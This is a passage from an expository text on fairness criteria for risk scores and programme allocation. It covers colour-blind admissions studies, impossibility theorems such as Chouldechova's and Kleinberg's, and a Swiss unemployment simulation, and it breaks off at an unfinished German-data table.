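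Some recent methods don't use the protected attribute even in training, but they still construct groups. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes an algorithm that learns from the features how to divide people into groups, with a classifier for each. If the learned groups can match the real ones, the result is at least as good, by the method's own measure, as dividing people by the actual attribute. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) infers hidden groups from patterns in the data and removes the part of each feature that those groups predict. It warns that the resulting equality applies to the estimated groups and may not extend to the real ones.

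### The economics of colour-blind admissions

Economists encountered the same problem when some American states barred public universities from considering race in admissions. Texas, for instance, guaranteed a place at a public university to everyone in the top tenth of their high-school class. Such policies can raise the number of black students without using anyone's race, because many schools have mostly black pupils.

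Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2003), in *Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, worked out how a college would design the best policy of this kind. It would predict each applicant's academic performance as β·x, a weighted sum of their traits, and the probability that they are black as γ·x, another weighted sum of the same traits. It would then admit everyone for whom

(β + θγ)·x > μ,

where θ is the price of diversity and μ depends on the number of places. This is a linear version of the selection formula for blind rules. A trait j gets the weight βⱼ + θγⱼ, so one that predicts good performance can count for little, or even count against an applicant, if it is rare among black students. If the college could consider race, it would keep the weights β and use two cut-offs.

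They took the students who entered seven selective colleges in 1989 and imagined that each college had to choose half of them while keeping the same percentage of black students. They measured success by the students' predicted class rank after four years. They estimated that, compared with choosing on predicted rank alone, colour-blind policies worsened the chosen students' predicted rank by four to five times as much as policies that considered race.

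The revised manuscript of the study, *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (Fryer, Loury and Yuret, 2006), became a journal article in 2008. It reports that ignoring race lowered performance by less than one percentage point at one college and by more than 6.6 points at another. At most colleges, the loss was about as large as the loss from ignoring test scores or school grades. These figures are compatible with the earlier ratio, since four or five times a small loss can still be small. Colleges in the revised study could also use the racial composition of an applicant's neighbourhood and the applicant's family ties to former students, both of which help to predict race.

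The largest loss was at a college that would have admitted no black students on predicted performance alone but needed 16 to meet its target. The smallest was at a college that would have admitted 5 and needed 7 more. These are rough estimates, because the data covered only students who had enrolled and the models explained less than 40 per cent of the variation in class rank. Under the policies designed to admit more black students, colleges would also have admitted more Hispanic students and fewer white and Asian students.

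Evidence from admissions to Chicago's selective public high schools points the same way. The schools replaced racial quotas with a system based on where applicants live. In *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, Ellison and Pathak (2021) attributed about three-quarters of the fall in average entrance scores at the top schools to not considering race explicitly. They had concluded in a 2016 working paper that no race-neutral policy could restore the earlier share of minority pupils without a substantial loss of efficiency.

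In *A Remark on Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, Ray and Sethi (2009) studied a college that knows only each applicant's test score. They proved that, under very mild conditions, the blind policy with the highest average score must admit some students while rejecting others who scored higher. In their example, a disadvantaged group makes up 40 per cent of applicants and scores 0 on average, compared with 1.6 for everyone else. The college can admit a quarter of applicants. If it admits the highest scorers, the disadvantaged group gets 1 per cent of the places. The other policies in the table raise this to 20 per cent.

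| Policy | Scores admitted | Average score, disadvantaged group | Average score, others | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | Above 1.76 | 1.99 | 2.27 | 2.26 |
| Separate cut-offs | Above 0.81 for the disadvantaged group, above 1.90 for others | 1.16 | 2.37 | 2.13 |
| Best blind policy | Between 0.07 and 0.30, or above 1.94 | 0.23 | 2.28 | 1.87 |
| Best blind policy without reversals | Above 2.13, plus 14 per cent of those between −0.92 and 2.13 | 0.15 | 2.15 | 1.75 |

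The best blind policy admits students with a score of 0.2 and rejects those with 1.8. Between 77 and 87 per cent of applicants in the lower band belong to the disadvantaged group. Applicants with higher scores would raise the average but include too many students from outside the group, and those with lower scores would reduce the average too much. A student who expected to score 0.5 could therefore improve their chance of admission by deliberately answering a few questions wrongly. Ray and Sethi suggest that a college could disguise such a policy by recruiting from two kinds of school, elite ones and largely segregated ones with weaker results.

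Fryer and colleagues also worry that colour-blind policies discourage effort, because they weaken the link between qualifications and admission. In their model, as a college using a colour-blind policy approaches equal admission rates for both groups, the share of applicants who work hard approaches zero. Separate cut-offs do not have this effect. The argument applies less well to employment services, which give places to people with poor prospects and do not want anyone to worsen their prospects to get a place.

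### When blind and group-aware rules coincide

If an agency can infer a person's sex with certainty from their record, it can apply separate cut-offs by sex without asking for it. The blind rule then selects the same people as the group-aware one. Lipton and colleagues think such a rule deserves as much suspicion as one that uses sex directly.

The dispute also disappears at the opposite extreme, where every record is equally common among women and men. Any rule based on records then selects equal shares of both, so there is nothing to adjust. The difficulties arise between these extremes, where records are related to sex closely enough to make the shares unequal but not closely enough for the agency to correct them precisely.

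A blind method therefore gives designers an incentive to add features that predict the protected attribute, whether or not they predict the outcome, as Lipton and colleagues warn. Suppose the agency in the example adds a question about hobbies. Within each type, 80 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men answer "yes", but the answer has nothing to do with risk. The best blind rule then reaches 58 expected cases, up from 56 and close to the 58.75 under separate cut-offs. It rejects all type B people who answered "yes" (16 women and 4 men) and accepts all those who answered "no", so two people with the same work history and risk can get different decisions because of a hobby.

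### What equal treatment of equal records can justify

Defenders of blind rules can accept all of this and still argue that treating people with equal records equally is valuable in itself, even if it loses some expected cases. Separate cut-offs fail to provide this equal treatment for type B. The simple answer to the hobby question is to restrict the permitted features to those that bear on a person's job prospects.

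The blind rule in the example guarantees equal treatment only to people whose records are identical, but the principle of equal treatment usually requires more. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, cite a version by Dwork and colleagues under which people who are similar with respect to a task should get similar decisions. The blind rule does not meet this standard. The risks of types A and B differ by only 5 percentage points, but a type A person has a 50 per cent chance of a place and a type B person is certain of one. Types A and C differ by 20 points and have the same chance.

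Restricting the features does not solve this either, because it limits which features the agency may use but not how much weight each one gets. Even if every feature that defines type A is relevant to finding work, the adjustment still lowers that type's score because most people of that type are women.

Fazelpour and Lipton give an example from graduate admissions, where an applicant's choice of subfield is clearly relevant. A blind adjustment meant to admit more women will favour subfields that many women already choose, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. It helps women where they are already well represented and penalises them where they are scarcest. It may also steer future applicants away from the subfields with the fewest women. Separate cut-offs for men and women would help women in every subfield.

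Fryer and colleagues mention two other reasons for choosing a blind policy. It may be easier to defend politically, and it may improve the standing of selected people from the preferred group relative to the others selected. The second effect depends on the population. In Ray and Sethi's example, the gap in average scores between the two groups of admitted students is 1.21 under separate cut-offs and 2.05 under the best blind policy, and they fear the larger gap would entrench stereotypes. In the example with 200 people, the blind rule slightly narrows the gap in average risk between the women and men who get a place, from 8 percentage points to 7.

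The case for equal treatment is weakest where the same record indicates different risks for women and men. Ben-Porat and colleagues cite research showing that having children is associated with more time at work for men and less for women. Suppose that among otherwise identical job seekers with children, the risk is 0.70 for mothers and 0.40 for fathers, and there are equal numbers of both. A group-blind score would be 0.55 for everyone. With a cut-off of 0.60, the mothers get no help, although their risk is well above it. Lowering the cut-off to 0.50 would include the mothers but also give places to the fathers, who are less likely to need them.

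Ben-Porat and colleagues constructed a similar case for a bank. Ignoring the group makes good borrowers so hard to tell from bad ones that lending becomes too risky, and both groups and the bank lose. An employment service could reduce the problem by asking who looks after the children, but the answer would also make it easier to infer a person's sex.

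## Which kind of equality to aim for when the criteria conflict

After deciding whether its rule may use the protected attribute, an agency still has to decide what the rule should equalise. In the example with 200 people and 90 places, separate cut-offs for women and men equalise their shares of places and almost achieve equal opportunity, but they make precision less equal. The table gives the rates in per cent. The true positive rate is the share of future long-term unemployed people who get a place, and the false positive rate is the share of everyone else who gets one. The false omission rate is the share of people turned down who would become long-term unemployed.

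| Rule | Group | Share with a place | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by risk | Women | 60 | 78.8 | 39.6 | 68.3 | 27.5 |
| | Men | 30 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 66.7 | 37.1 |
| Separate cut-offs | Women | 45 | 60.1 | 28.6 | 69.4 | 37.7 |
| | Men | 45 | 59.8 | 32.4 | 61.1 | 33.6 |
| Best blind rule for equal shares | Women | 45 | 56.7 | 32.3 | 65.6 | 40.9 |
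| | Men | 45 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 58.9 | 35.5 |

Separate cut-offs lower the men's precision because they let in men at lower risk.

### The identity behind the conflict

Suppose a group has n people and a share p of them would have the bad outcome. A rule then selects TPR × np people who would have it and FPR × n(1 − p) people who would not, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Dividing the second number by the first gives (1 − precision)/precision, and rearranging gives

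FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × TPR.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the ratio of their false positive rates must equal the ratio of their odds, p/(1 − p), where p is a group's base rate. In the example the odds are 52/48 for women and 46/54 for men, so the false positive rate would have to be 27 per cent higher for women. With the Swiss rates of long-term unemployment, it would have to be 17 per cent higher for women than for men, and 91 per cent higher for non-citizens than for citizens.

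The agency can avoid this conflict only by selecting nobody or by achieving a precision of 100 per cent, which makes the false positive rate zero in both groups. If the false omission rates also have to match, the agency must find every case too, which requires perfect prediction.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether American defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. COMPAS's developer replied that its high-risk label was equally precise for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51 per cent of black and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a label with equal precision could not also have equal error rates.

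### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who would have the bad outcome have the same average score in each group.
- People who would not have it also have the same average score in each group.

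A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the bad outcome is equally common in both groups. A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people who would have the bad outcome and y the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, or

y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p).

Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means prediction is perfect. If p is the same in both groups, the agency can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the score p, but that score doesn't help it choose between people.

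Because the scores in the example are calibrated, the average scores of women and men with the same outcome have to differ. Among people who would become long-term unemployed, the average is 0.61 for women and 0.53 for men. Among everyone else, it is 0.42 for women and 0.40 for men. The theorem applies to a blind rule too, since the scores that Kleinberg and colleagues studied depend only on a person's features. It also applies when caseworkers estimate risks by hand.

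Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even a score that only nearly satisfies all three conditions must either predict nearly perfectly or apply to groups with nearly equal rates of the bad outcome. It therefore matters how much the groups' rates differ. If a rule selected 60 per cent of future cases and 30 per cent of everyone else in every group, its precision at the Swiss rates would be 61 per cent for women and 57 per cent for men, a gap that an agency might accept. But it would be 68 per cent for non-citizens and 53 per cent for citizens.

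Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated how much inequality has to remain. They require only that scores be calibrated for the population as a whole. The weighted gaps in average scores and the weighted gaps in calibration then add up to

mean squared error × [P(woman | bad outcome) − P(woman | no bad outcome)].

In the example this total is 0.2085 × 0.0600 = 0.0125. The original scores are calibrated for each sex, so the total consists entirely of gaps in average scores. The blind adjustment that moves types A and C to 0.60 almost closes the gap among future cases, whose average scores become 0.566 for women and 0.562 for men. But a score of 0.60 now corresponds to a risk of 66 per cent among women and 54 per cent among men. The total rises slightly, to 0.0128, because the adjusted scores are less accurate.

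When Elzayn and Goldin tested existing fairness methods on COMPAS data, they also found that methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase another, and that the total of the gaps grew as accuracy fell. Better predictions reduce the total, which is a strong argument for improving the score before adjusting it. But the total is a poor measure of overall fairness because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

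Their identity takes this simple form only for yes-or-no outcomes. If an agency instead predicted how many months a person will be unemployed, a score could sometimes be both calibrated and balanced without being perfect. This requires the features that the score uses to account for the entire difference between groups, which is unlikely in real records.

Statistical parity also conflicts with the other criteria. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that no two of statistical parity, equal error rates and calibration can hold together when the outcome is more common in one group. A calibrated score has a higher average in the higher-risk group, so it cannot have the same distribution in both. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines when parity and equalised odds can both hold. The share of a group that gets a place is p × TPR + (1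 − p) × FPR, where p is the share of the group with the outcome, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Equalised odds requires both rates to be the same in each group. If p differs between the groups, their shares can then match only if TPR = FPR, which makes the rule no better than a lottery.

### What each criterion does to the places

The next table shows how the agency would distribute its 90 places to reach as many expected cases as possible under each requirement. The numbers of women and men are for rules that use sex openly. The last column shows what a blind rule could achieve.

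| Requirement | Women | Men | Cases reached, using sex | Cases reached, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 61 | 61 |
| Equal precision and equal false omission rates | 56 | 34 | 58.1 | Impossible |
| Equalised odds | 46 | 44 | 57.7 | 53.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 45 | 45 | 58.7 | 56.1 |
| Statistical parity | 45 | 45 | 58.75 | 56 |
| Statistical parity and equalised odds | 45 | 45 | 44.1 | 44.1 |

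Equal precision leaves women with the most places because it allows selecting more people from the group with more cases. If the agency gave the 56 places for women to those at highest risk, it could reach about 38 future cases, but precision would then be higher for women than for men. To equalise precision, the agency has to give some of those places to women at lower risk instead, and it reaches only 36 cases.

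Every requirement in the table moves programme places from women to men, because women are the higher-risk group. Whether this is an improvement depends on how a place affects the person who gets it.

### When a place is a benefit

The best argument for equal opportunity is that, when a programme helps people, the people an agency wrongs are those who needed it and did not get it. Rodolfa and colleagues reason that a programme with few places cannot reach everyone in need, but can at least give people in need the same chance whatever their group. *Case Study* (2020), about social services meant to prevent further misdemeanour charges, similarly argues that each group's share of the people served should reflect its share of the people in need.

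The false omission rate also counts people who miss out. For programmes that help people, *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing predictive models, recommends checking both this rate and the share of cases missed. But *Case Study* notes that the false omission rate is of little use when a programme is very small, because it then stays close to each group's overall rate of the bad outcome. If the agency in the example had only ten places, it could give them all to type A women. Of the women it turned down, 50 per cent would still become long-term unemployed, compared with 46 per cent of the men.

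The argument for equal opportunity relies on the recorded outcome being a good measure of need. Statistical parity is easier to defend when the recorded outcome is a poor measure. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) associates parity with decisions such as access to education, where people disagree about the correct outcome or expect the records to be biased. An employment service knows fairly reliably who stayed unemployed for a year, so it has less reason to choose parity, which ignores this information. It may still prefer parity if it thinks everyone who registers has an equal claim to support.

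Calibration has a different justification. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if a score of 0.60 means a higher risk for women than for men, caseworkers have a reason to treat people with the same score differently. Equal precision applies this idea to programme places, so that women given places are as likely to need them as men given places. But neither condition guarantees that women and men in need have similar chances of getting a place, as the ranking by risk shows.

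Equal false positive rates are the hardest kind of equality to justify when the programme is a benefit, because a person who would have found work anyway is hardly wronged by getting extra help. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes this point about defendants: if a high-risk rating brought help, equalising false positive rates would mean setting a higher cut-off for black defendants and helping fewer of them. The objection also applies to equalised odds, which requires equal false positive rates.

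### When a place is a burden

Some programmes take up people's time without helping them, and an agency may cut the benefits of anyone who does not attend. Assigning people to such a programme wrongs those who would have found work without it. Chouldechova showed that when every high-risk person gets the same penalty, a difference in false positive rates leads directly to a difference in average penalties. If the programme in the example were a compulsory 100-hour course, then among people who would have found work in time, women would spend an average of 40 hours on it and men 19 hours under the ranking by risk. Under equalised odds, both groups would spend an average of 32 hours.

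The same assignments look fair by the standard of equal precision. Of those on the course, 32 per cent of the women (19) and 33 per cent of the men (10) did not need it. However, those 19 women are 40 per cent of all women who did not need the course, while the 10 men are 19 per cent of all such men. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* compares these two measures to the share of prisoners who are innocent and the share of innocent people who are in prison.

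It is hard to choose a criterion by rule of thumb. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) says that fairness often depends on precision when a decision punishes people and on the true positive rate when it helps them. *Aequitas* recommends checking both precision and false positive rates for punitive decisions, but the two checks can give different results. On COMPAS data, Aequitas rated the false positive rates of women and men as fair, but the share of false positives among people labelled high-risk (one minus precision) was 1.34 times as large for women as for men.

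The best argument for equal false positive rates is that people who would have managed alone did nothing to deserve the burden of a programme, so their risk of bearing it should not depend on their group. The best argument for equal precision is that an agency should need equally strong grounds before it imposes a burden on anyone. *Fairness in machine learning* sides against equalising false positive rates, which depend on how risks are spread within each group as well as on the standard applied (the problem of inframarginality). Precision has the same problem, so equal precision does not guarantee an equal standard either.

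Statistical parity spreads a burden evenly across groups, regardless of who might need the programme. It makes most sense for obligations that have little to do with risk, such as a random check of job applications.

A programme often benefits some participants and burdens others. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, allow for this by assigning a value to each combination of decision and outcome. A place could be worth 1 to someone who would otherwise have stayed unemployed and −0.5 to someone it keeps from looking for work. The agency can then compare the average value for women and men instead of choosing between error rates. Ranking by risk would give women an average of 0.32 and men 0.15, while separate cut-offs that select equal shares of each group would give women 0.24 and men 0.19.

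### Criteria that can be combined

The impossibility results apply when a single score or decision has to meet all the conditions. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) avoid the conflict by requiring the scores to be calibrated and the decisions to have equal error rates across groups. They prove that such decisions can come from one cut-off on calibrated scores if, in every group, precision is at least as high as the cut-off and the false omission rate is below it.

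The equalised-odds rule in the example meets this condition at a cut-off of 0.50. Its precision is 67 per cent for women and 61 per cent for men, and its false omission rates are 39 per cent for women and 34 per cent for men. The agency could give selected women a score of 0.67 and selected men 0.61, and give the remaining women 0.39 and the remaining men 0.34. These scores are calibrated for both sexes, and a caseworker who selects everyone above 0.50 achieves equalised odds without knowing anyone's sex. Precision still differs between women and men, as the identity requires.

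Such crude scores discard much of what the agency knows, so Reich and Vijaykumar search for the most accurate scores that lead to the same error rates across groups. Their method adjusts each group's scores separately and with some randomness. The agency can apply the cut-off without knowing the protected attribute, but it needs that attribute to produce each person's score.

Researchers removed the racial differences in error rates from COMPAS while keeping the scores calibrated. They also used American survey data to predict whether people would be able to pay their rent and bills, and imagined a lender that approves applicants with at least about a 90 per cent chance of being able to pay. Without an adjustment, the lender would approve 79.5 per cent of creditworthy applicants with higher education and 66.1 per cent of those without. The adjustment brought both figures to 72.7 per cent.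 Leaving out sensitive features instead of adjusting lowered the figures to 60.3 and 51.8 per cent, and cost the lender more.

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, have the opposite priority and keep both precision and false omission rates equal across groups. A single cut-off usually fails to do this, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. They work out which pairs of the two rates are possible for each group, then choose the most accurate pair that is possible for all of them. For a fixed number of places, this is the pair with the highest precision. The rule generally requires a lottery in at least one group, and it always requires knowing each person's group.

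On COMPAS data, the most accurate rule with equal precision and false omission rates across groups selected white defendants with a score of at least 7 and other defendants with a score of at least 6. It was right for 67.7 per cent of people, compared with 68.1 per cent for the best rule without a fairness requirement. No other rule with equal precision and false omission rates could come closer to equalised odds. The small loss of accuracy is not surprising, because COMPAS scores were already close to being calibrated for both groups.

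Adding statistical parity and equal error rates requires much larger trade-offs. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) aimed for gaps between groups of at most 5 percentage points in selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision. Their method chooses target rates for each group and reaches them by combining group-specific cut-offs with random decisions, so it also needs the protected attribute for every case.

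| Data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Precision gap before | Precision gap after | False omission gap before | False omission gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, two groups | 68% | 61% | 7 points | 7 points | 3 points | 15 points |
| American incomes, five groups | 79% | 69% | 23 points | 7 points | 8 points | 23 points |

The gaps in the other three rates fell to 5 points or less. Even a rule fitted with knowledge of the test data reached only 62 and 69 per cent accuracy, so most of the loss comes from combining the criteria rather than from the method. The gap also widened in the one rate that the method did not constrain. When Jiang and Dobriban instead limited the gaps in true positive rates, precision and false omission rates to 10 points on the income data, accuracy fell to 57 per cent and the gap in selection rates rose to 48 points.

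### Limits on the cost of equality

Satisfying only one criterion usually reduces performance much less. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) measured how much each criterion lowers the true positive rate when an agency has a limited number of places. Depending on the dataset, the average loss across different numbers of places ranged from 0.1 to 6.2 percentage points under statistical parity and from 0.1 to 1.3 points under equal opportunity. The loss depended heavily on how many places there were.

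Measurements like these cannot rule out a large loss elsewhere, so Bachmat and Livni Navon looked for criteria with a guaranteed limit on the loss. Their variant of equal opportunity, which counts only reachable cases, always keeps at least 1/m of the cases that an unadjusted rule reaches, where m is the number of groups. This is half for two groups, but only a quarter for the four combinations of sex and citizenship. The proof shows that no better guarantee is possible.

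They also adapted proportional fairness, a criterion from research on dividing resources. For two groups of equal size, it maximises the number of cases reached in one group multiplied by the number reached in the other. This discourages an agency from neglecting either group, but also from wasting places where its predictions are poor. If the scores are calibrated, the rule reaches at least half as many cases as ranking by risk. In the example, it gives about 48 places to women and 42 to men and reaches 59.3 cases, 1.7 fewer than ranking by risk. Both criteria use a separate cut-off for each group, so the agency needs to know each person's protected attribute when it assigns places.

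An agency does not have to try every method to find out what it would lose. Wilms and Heitz proved that if fairness depends on one average per group, such as the true positive rate, the best compromises between fairness and the agency's own goals always use a cut-off for each group. Equalised odds involves two averages, which is why it can require lotteries. The agency can calculate the best compromises using only the distribution of risks within each group, and these compromises can serve as a benchmark for any system, including a blind one.

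For some measures of fairness, the best rule selects people below a group's cut-off instead of above it, so it passes over those at highest risk. An agency should check for this before adopting a rule that seems good in theory.

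## Whether fairer scores lead to fairer outcomes

Fairness criteria for risk scores and programme places do not cover what happens to people afterwards. An agency can give women and men equal shares of the places and still leave the gender gap in long-term unemployment as wide as before. Zezulka and Genin used the Swiss records from 2003 to simulate whether more equal scores would narrow this gap.

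### The Swiss simulation

They fitted their risk scores on half of a sample of 64,296 people and compared policies on the other half. Of the 32,148 people in that second half, 8,363 had attended one of six programmes. Job-search programmes had 5,868 participants, language courses 723, personality training 582, computer courses 446, vocational training 423 and employment programmes 321. Computer courses and vocational training lowered the risk of long-term unemployment most, by about 11 percentage points each on average, but together they had places for fewer than 3 per cent of the 32,148 people.

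Zezulka and Genin calculated three scores for each person: one unconstrained, one constrained to approximate statistical parity and one constrained to approximate equal opportunity. The gap between the shares of women and men scoring above 0.5 fell from 11.6 percentage points with the unconstrained score to 4.1 under statistical parity and 1.9 under equal opportunity. All three scores were about equally accurate.

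The researchers combined each score with two priority rules. The Flemish rule put the people at highest risk first. Their version of the Austrian rule started with people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk, again with the highest risk first, and put everyone else behind them in random order. Each person then got either the best available programme for them or a random one. The table shows the resulting gap in long-term unemployment between women and men, in percentage points. The gap was 3.9 points at the start.

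| Priority and programme | Actual size, unconstrained | Actual size, parity | Actual size, equal opportunity | Five times larger, unconstrained | Five times larger, parity | Five times larger, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish, best | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Flemish, random | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Austrian, best | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
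| Austrian, random | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

In every row, both constrained scores left a wider gap than the unconstrained score. The differences are small at the programmes' actual size. With Flemish priority and the best programme for each person, the equal opportunity constraint left about 70 more women and 70 fewer men long-term unemployed than the unconstrained score. With programmes five times as large, it left about 160 more women and 180 fewer men long-term unemployed.

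In Zezulka and Genin's results, the constraints changed who benefited but hardly affected the overall rate of long-term unemployment. With Flemish priority and the best programme for each person, the rate fell from 41.4 to 38.6 per cent whichever score they used. With the larger programmes, it was 34.6 per cent without a constraint and 34.5 per cent with either one. These results do not support the claim in their abstract that the constraints undermine efforts to lower long-term unemployment overall.

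The choice of programme mattered more for the overall rate. Giving people the best available programme instead of a random one lowered the rate by about 1.5 points with programmes at their actual size and 3.7 points at five times that size. The Austrian rule, which its supporters defend as efficient, did no better than the Flemish one, and the two led to practically the same overall rate when people got the best programme for them. The gap between women and men was slightly wider under the Austrian rule with unconstrained scores, but about the same under both rules with constrained scores.

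### Why equal scores kept the gap open

Women had higher predicted risks, so the unconstrained score gave more of them priority for the effective courses. The constraints made women's scores more like men's, and some places on those courses went to men instead. Long-term unemployment then fell by similar amounts in both groups, and most of the original gap between them remained.

The mechanism is easy to write down. Let a be the share of a group that gets a place and τ the average reduction in risk among those who do. Then

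gap afterwards = gap before − (τ_women × a_women − τ_men × a_men).

In the example with 200 people, if the agency ranks people by risk, a programme that cuts every participant's risk by 10 percentage points narrows the gap in long-term unemployment between the two groups from 6 points to 3. If the agency instead gives places to 45 per cent of each group, long-term unemployment falls by 4.5 points in both and the gap stays at 6.

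The Swiss simulation provides evidence about equalised scores, but it did not test blind post-processing. Zezulka and Genin imposed their constraints while training the model, and the model used each person's gender. A blind rule that equalises shares would probably affect the gap in a similar way, since it also moves places from women to men. If the programme in the example prevented one in five of the expected cases it reaches, the gap would be 1.8 points under ranking by risk, 5.25 under separate cut-offs and 5.4 under the best blind rule. The size of the difference in real records is unknown.

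### What the forecast assumes

To forecast outcomes under a new policy, Zezulka and Genin combine past results with the new assignments:

P_new(Y = 1 | s) = Σ P_old(Y = 1 | s, x, t) × P_old(x | s) × P_new(t | s, x).

Here Y = 1 means a person becomes long-term unemployed, s is their group, x is their record and t is their programme. The sum runs over all records and programmes. The first factor is how often people with a given record became long-term unemployed after a given programme. The second is how common the record is in the group. The third comes from the policy the agency wants to test.

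The forecast relies on the usual assumptions for estimating programme effects from past records, most importantly that no unrecorded factor influenced both assignment and outcomes. To make that assumption more plausible, Zezulka and Genin included information about caseworkers and their assessments when estimating the effects, but not when calculating the risk scores.

Two further assumptions concern the future:

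- Each programme remains as effective as before for people with a given record, however many others attend it.
- The people who register as unemployed have the same mix of records as before.

The assumption of stable effects rules out displacement, where a programme helps its participants by getting them jobs that other job seekers would have had. If that were a programme's only effect, giving it to everyone would achieve nothing. The possibility of displacement makes the results for larger programmes less certain. Vocational training would grow from 423 places to more than 2,000, and its graduates might compete for the same vacancies.

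The assumption about who registers is not strictly true either, because some people who find work through a programme later lose it and register again with a different record. Zezulka and Genin expect this effect to be small because far more people are employed than unemployed.

The researchers did not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects, several of which come from small programmes. They also had to use the same kind of estimates to choose the best programme for each person and to predict the result, which probably makes assigning people this way look better than it would be in practice. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than differences of a few tenths of a point, such as the one between the Flemish and Austrian rules.

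### When using a score makes it unfair

A score can also stop meeting a fairness criterion because the agency uses it. Suppose that a score gives 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men a risk of 0.60, and everyone else a risk of 0.40. The agency gives places to everyone with the higher risk. It reaches 30 of the 50 expected cases in each group, so the rule satisfies equal opportunity. The score is also calibrated.

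Now suppose the programme prevents half of the cases it reaches among women and none among men. A year later, the records contain 35 cases among women, 15 of whom had a place, and 50 among men, 30 of whom had one. The rule would appear to disadvantage women only because the programme worked for them. An auditor using these records would find that the agency reached 43 per cent of the women's cases and 60 per cent of the men's. Calibration would also fail, because 30 per cent of the women with a score of 0.60 became long-term unemployed, compared with 60 per cent of the men.

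If the agency retrained its model on these records without accounting for the programme, the model would assign such women a risk of only 0.30. The agency would then stop helping the people for whom the programme works best.

A score that satisfies separation or sufficiency at training will violate it after deployment if using the score changes outcomes differently in the two groups, which is likely in practice but not certain. Zezulka and Genin, who attribute the general result to Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), say that the score is bound to violate the criterion, which is too strong. If the programme in the example also prevented half of the cases it reached among men, both criteria would still hold.

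Statistical parity avoids the problem because it does not involve outcomes. Berk and colleagues, whom Zezulka and Genin cite, recommend it for this reason. But a criterion can remain satisfied after deployment without being useful. In the Swiss simulation with Flemish priority, the parity constraint left the gap at 3.9 points.

### Correcting for the risk people face without help

Fairness can also be defined by what would happen to people without help. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, call one such criterion counterfactual equalised odds. It requires equal selection rates across groups among people who would have the bad outcome without help, and also among people who would not. The usual version uses recorded outcomes, which past help has already changed.

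Their example is a school district that assigns tutors. Without a tutor, 40 per cent of the minority group and 20 per cent of the majority would fail. Before the district introduces a prediction tool, 60 per cent of the minority students who need a tutor get one, compared with 40 per cent of the majority students who need one. The tool satisfies equalised odds on the recorded outcomes because, in both groups, it flags 80 per cent of students who failed and 10 per cent of those who passed.

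Some students in the records passed only because they had a tutor, and the tool counts them as students who did not need one. If tutoring works for a share g of the students who would otherwise fail, the tool flags 0.80 − 0.42g of the minority students in need and 0.80 − 0.28g of the majority students in need. That is 59 and 66 per cent if g = 0.5, and 38 and 52 per cent if tutoring always works. In both cases the minority group is worse off than before the tool, when 60 per cent of its students in need had a tutor. The error grows as tutoring becomes more effective.

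Mishler and colleagues correct this by post-processing an existing yes-or-no prediction. They extend the randomised procedure of Hardt and colleagues, which keeps or reverses each prediction with a probability that depends only on the prediction and the person's group. They use a linear program to find the four probabilities that minimise errors while keeping the gaps within a permitted size. Both the errors and the gaps are measured against the outcomes people would have without help, which they estimate from people's records with doubly robust methods.

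The final rule is group-aware because it requires each person's group. A blind rule could be designed for the same goal by using each person's estimated risk without a programme as r(x) in the selection formula. It would also need group probabilities for the people who would have the bad outcome without help, but no record identifies all of them.

Equal predictions lead to equal decisions only if caseworkers follow the predictions, or if, among people with the same need, anything else caseworkers consider is unrelated to both the protected attribute and the prediction. Even then, as Zezulka and Genin point out, the criterion does not test how a policy changes inequality in outcomes. For example, women and men in need could have equal chances of a place in a programme that works only for men.

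### The same scores under different cut-offs

Which way an adjustment moves programme places can also depend on whom the agency wants to help. Kern, Bach and colleagues studied this with German employment records in *When small decisions have big impact* (2024). In a 2021 version of the study, they trained models on unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2015 and tested them on 89,710 spells from 2016. The models used 157 features, such as age, education and previous jobs, but not gender or nationality.

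They compared supporting the 10 per cent of spells with the highest predicted risk, the top 25 per cent, and the middle 50 per cent. The table shows percentage-point differences in the share selected by their most accurate model.

| Who gets support | Women minus men | Non-Germans minus Germans |
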